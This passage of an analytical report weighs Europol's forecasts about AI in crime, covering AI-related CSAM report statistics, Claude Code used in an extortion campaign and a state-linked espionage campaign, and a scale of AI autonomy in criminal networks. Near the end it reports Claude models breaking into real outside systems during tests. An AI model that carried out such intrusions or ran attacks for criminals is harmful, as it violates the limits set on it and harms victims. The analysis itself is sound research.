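| CSAM in training data, from Amazon | More than 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | More than 12,000 |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, for example to alter it | More than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
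| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |

NCMEC counts 182,000 reports in the three categories that cover generating, possessing, altering and attempting. That is at least 2.7 times the number in 2024, since all AI-related reports that year totalled 67,000. It is only 0.9% of all 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2025. Some of the 133,000 unclear reports probably belong in the group too, but adding all of them would raise the share to only 1.5%.

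For much of 2025 the public had no such breakdown. NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, and newspapers took this as a measure of AI-generated abuse images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that nearly 80% of these reports involved no AI-generated CSAM. The New York Times had corrected its story a day after publication to say that the total also included attempts to create material. Techdirt objects that the correction missed the main point, that most of the reports came from companies vetting their training data.

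The reporting form contributed to the mistake. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, explains that companies ticked the same box for old images in training data, newly generated images, and text requests for such images. It argues that NCMEC needs to redesign the form, because better reporting by Amazon alone would not solve the problem.

NCMEC's count of files is closer to what Europol was describing. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would be about 1% of the 14.6 million files that NCMEC labelled that year. The share therefore appears similarly small in the American and British data, though the two organisations work with different material and neither measures the EU separately.

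Europol's own chapter contains other explanations for the growth of CSAM, including phones with large storage, children's use of social media from an early age, sexual images that children take of themselves, and encrypted apps that connect offenders across borders. All of these were increasing the volume of material before image generators became widely available.

### Investigations and the law since the forecast

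Europol's warning about identification has better support. Over the three years in which NCMEC's staff labelled 158,000 AI-generated files, companies flagged only about 11,000 as AI-made, even though the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. Some companies may not have bothered to tick the box, but either way NCMEC had to sort the real files from the synthetic ones. IWF analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look. In 2025 they found that this no longer worked, because some were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. It remains unknown how many hours investigators lose to this problem, or whether it has delayed any rescue.

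Altered images are also depicting more identifiable children. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives figures from Report Remove, a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked or manipulated the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Children can be wrong about whether an image was altered, and more of them may now know about the service. In the United States, NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM.

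European police have published little about further operations aimed specifically at synthetic material. Europol wrote in 2026 that investigators had identified several platforms devoted to it, but it describes only the Danish one. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) includes a figure from Britain's National Crime Agency of nearly 1,000 arrests a month for online child sexual abuse, but the agency does not say how many involve AI.

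AI-generated CSAM is not yet illegal in every EU country, according to the IWF. A revised directive would criminalise producing or sharing it, but the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that legislators were still negotiating new rules in March 2026. In October, the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

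## Whether AI now runs cyber-attacks or criminal networks

People use AI to commit fraud and produce abuse images. Europol's boldest forecast, in its 2025 assessment, was that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", which would mark a new era in organised crime.

The forecast is hard to test because Europol did not explain what an AI-controlled criminal network would be. "Controlled" might mean that AI sets the aims and keeps the money, or only that it makes the daily decisions for a person who sets the aims and keeps the money. The network might consist of software agents, or of people who take orders from software.

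Europol did not explain how police could recognise a criminal network run by AI. Its indicators for criminal networks include the members' nationality, number and roles, and where the leaders live. An investigator could record AI as a sophisticated tool, but no indicator covers software that makes the decisions. The chapter on networks likewise describes people linked by family, language or shared origin, some of whose leaders still give orders from prison.

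Europol was more confident about cyber-attacks. It wrote that criminals will use AI to automate attacks, find new vulnerabilities and get past security products, but said only that they might use it to automate ransom negotiations and sort stolen data.

### A scale for judging cases

The four-step scale below is this report's own, not Europol's. It separates how much work AI does from who is in charge.

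| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a tool | Writes text or code, or makes images, on request | Plan the crime and carry it out |
| 2. AI under direction | Carries out most of an operation | Choose the aim, set the tasks and make the main decisions |
| 3. AI as manager | Runs the whole scheme, from choosing victims to collecting the money | Own the scheme and take the profit |
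| 4. AI without an owner | Runs the scheme and controls the proceeds | At most, work for the scheme or sell it services |

Europol's phrase clearly covers AI without an owner. It may also cover AI as manager, since the owner of a business doesn't have to control it day to day. It can't reasonably cover the two lower steps, where people still direct the crime.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

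The most detailed accounts of AI carrying out attacks come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic can see what its users tell the models to do, which police usually can't. It also has a commercial interest in these reports, because they can make its models look powerful and the company look vigilant.

In the summer of 2025 a hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The hacker obtained health records and financial information and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

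Accounts of how much the hacker did are less clear. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview in which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", which on its own suggests that the AI was managing it. But Klein also said that, with the help of agentic systems, "a single individual can conduct" what once took a team, which leaves the individual in charge.

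Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a state-linked operation aimed at about 30 organisations, which the company detected in September 2025. A human operator set tasks for groups of Claude Code copies, which looked for vulnerabilities and exploited them, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks, and analysed and extracted data. By Anthropic's account, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, at a speed no human could match.

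That percentage measures how much of the work AI did, not who was in charge. A person who picks the target and decides what to steal can control an operation while doing only a tenth of the work. The espionage campaign is therefore a case of AI acting under human direction. It also wasn't organised crime, because the attackers were gathering intelligence for a state.

Anthropic called the espionage campaign "a significant escalation" from the extortion case, so AI presumably had less autonomy in the extortion case. If a person still directed the espionage campaign, the extortion campaign belongs no higher on the scale. The extortion campaign is still good evidence for Europol's firmer forecast, because within five months of the 2025 assessment a criminal had automated much of an attack on real victims and repeated it across many organisations.

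Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which set out the extortion case that August, also describes someone who sold AI-generated ransomware as a service. AI was a tool in this case, since a person marketed the ransomware and left the attacks to the customers. In another case, a Chinese attacker used Claude for nearly all the tactics in a standard catalogue of hacking methods. This shows how versatile AI is, but the attacker may still have decided what to do at each stage.

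### Europol's 2026 account of agentic AI

Europol's 2026 IOCTA contains two statements about agentic AI that are hard to reconcile. In the chapter on fraud, Europol wrote that agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime". In the closing chapter, it wrote that cybercriminals "have already begun leveraging" agentic systems that can carry out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement.

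Both statements could be true if such use has begun but is still rare, or if it is further advanced in other cybercrime than in fraud. The bolder statement may also mean only that a system can run a whole workflow, even if criminals hand over just part of the work. This reading fits Europol's forecast that criminals will use agentic AI in fraud to automate "parts of the criminal process". Voice bots in fraud centres already automate parts of it.

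Europol cites no case or endnote for the bolder statement. The statement describes the present, but it appears in a chapter that Europol introduces as examples of how cybercrime might look in the future. None of the boxed cases in the IOCTA involves an AI agent. Europol may have based the statement on unpublished cases, but most of its information was qualitative and would not show how common such cases are.

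Europol's evidence on ransomware mostly concerns AI as a tool that criminals use. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and reported that attacks were "steadily increasing", but gave no number. AI-powered tools for assembling code help criminals produce new versions of ransomware, as do leaked source code and rented platforms. Groups that rent out ransomware are adding AI features to attract customers. But Europol attributes the growing number of brands partly to rivalry between criminals and to police operations that break up groups.

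Ransomware groups now sell some of the services that Europol thought AI could automate. In August 2025 DragonForce, a largely Russian-speaking group, announced that it would analyse the data its customers had stolen and write call scripts and letters to pressure the victims. The fee can exceed 20% of the ransom. Other platforms include help with ransom negotiations. A language model could do much of this work, but Europol does not say whether the groups use one.

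Europol gives no figure for the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI. A 2025 paper from MIT's Sloan business school put it at about 80%, but the school later withdrew the paper. The true share is unknown, and the withdrawal is not evidence that it is low.

### Who runs the most threatening networks

If AI were taking control of major criminal networks, Europol's *Decoding the EU’s most threatening criminal networks* (June 2026) might show some sign of it. EU states and partner countries identified 731 networks, 533 of which were not on the 2024 list. Europol still found that the factors that make the networks threatening "remain largely unchanged".

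Much of the criminal networks' business is physical. Just over 36% of the networks specialise in drug trafficking, and more than half deal in drugs in some way. AI might help them plan a shipment or forge an invoice, but people still have to get cocaine out of ports.

The networks also depend on the legal economy, and about 85% of them use legal businesses. Most often they set up a company, infiltrate the management of an existing one, or bribe or threaten the people who run it. Drug traffickers use these companies to transport and store drugs as well as to hide money. Software can do the paperwork, but people have to act as the owners and managers.

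Ransomware is a more likely place to find AI in control, because the attacks happen online and the victims pay in cryptocurrency. Cyber-attacks are the main activity of only 1.9% of the criminal networks, or about 14 of them. Europol describes these as organisations of people, in which a small core group directs the work and may recruit programmers, system administrators and specialists in breaking into computer networks. The core group may also hire outsiders for accounting, recruitment and marketing.

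In a common ransomware arrangement, affiliates carry out the attacks and keep about 80% of each ransom. That gives the core group a strong financial reason to replace them with AI agents, if the agents become good enough. In its account of the ransomware groups, Europol does not report that any has done so.

The number of people in the listed networks has risen from almost 80,000 in 2024 to more than 400,000. One would expect it to fall if AI were replacing criminals, but the rise is weak evidence because a few very large networks in cyber-attacks and online fraud account for most of it, and Europol acknowledges that the line between a member and a service provider is increasingly blurred. An investment fraud operation that police dismantled in 2026 gives a better idea of how much labour online crime can still require. It had around 450 employees in several Albanian call centres, with team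 leaders and higher management.

Europol's language about AI in the same study is much stronger than its data. Europol writes that AI-powered tools are expanding criminals' capabilities "exponentially" and that a far-reaching transformation of organised crime has begun, but neither the chapter on the networks' activities nor the passage on technology gives the number of networks that use AI.

Europol gives no figure for AI, though it does count much rarer features. It reports that 6% of the networks exploit young people and about 5% have a link with terrorism. The AI figure may be missing because police find it hard to recognise when AI is used.

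The study could also miss changes that are already happening. Each country chose its own criteria and how many networks to report, so the list partly reflects national police priorities. Europol admits significant gaps in its intelligence on the networks behind cyber-attacks, whose leaders often live in countries beyond the reach of EU police.

The study doesn't cover lone offenders, since the smallest network on the list has two members. This omission matters because the extortion case suggests a different future from the one Europol forecast. If one person with an AI agent can do the work of a team, AI may lead to smaller groups and more criminals working alone, rather than networks controlled by AI.

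### Capability and criminal use

AI models have become far better at hacking since Europol made its forecast. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network unaided in every completed run. But the models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

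Neither report shows a criminal network run by AI. The British institute chose the target and built the computer network, so there was no victim. In Anthropic's tests the outside systems were real, but the models were working on tasks that testers had set, and nobody was running a criminal business.

Besides breaking in, such a business has to pressure the victim, collect the money, launder it, and rebuild the operation when police seize its servers. More than 90% of the networks in Europol's 2026 study launder their own proceeds. Ransomware groups do this partly by moving funds quickly between cryptocurrencies, which software could in principle do with little human help. An AI manager is therefore more plausible in ransomware than in the drug trade, but neither Europol's two 2026 assessments nor the two campaigns Anthropic reported provide an example.

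The evidence about criminals is also older than the most capable models. The extortion campaign took place in mid-2025, and the IOCTA draws on investigations from the same year. Criminals may have gone further in 2026 without anyone publishing the case.

They may also have done so without anyone noticing. Anthropic could study the extortion campaign because the hacker used its service. A criminal who runs a model on a private server leaves no record with an AI company. Europol reports that language models without the usual safety limits are available on the dark web.

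To show that an AI was in charge, police would probably need to seize the system's records and find that it had chosen victims and set ransoms over many attacks without instructions. Proving that a scheme had no owner would be harder, because investigators would have to show that no person could stop it or withdraw the money. From the outside, such a scheme looks much like one whose owner is well hidden.
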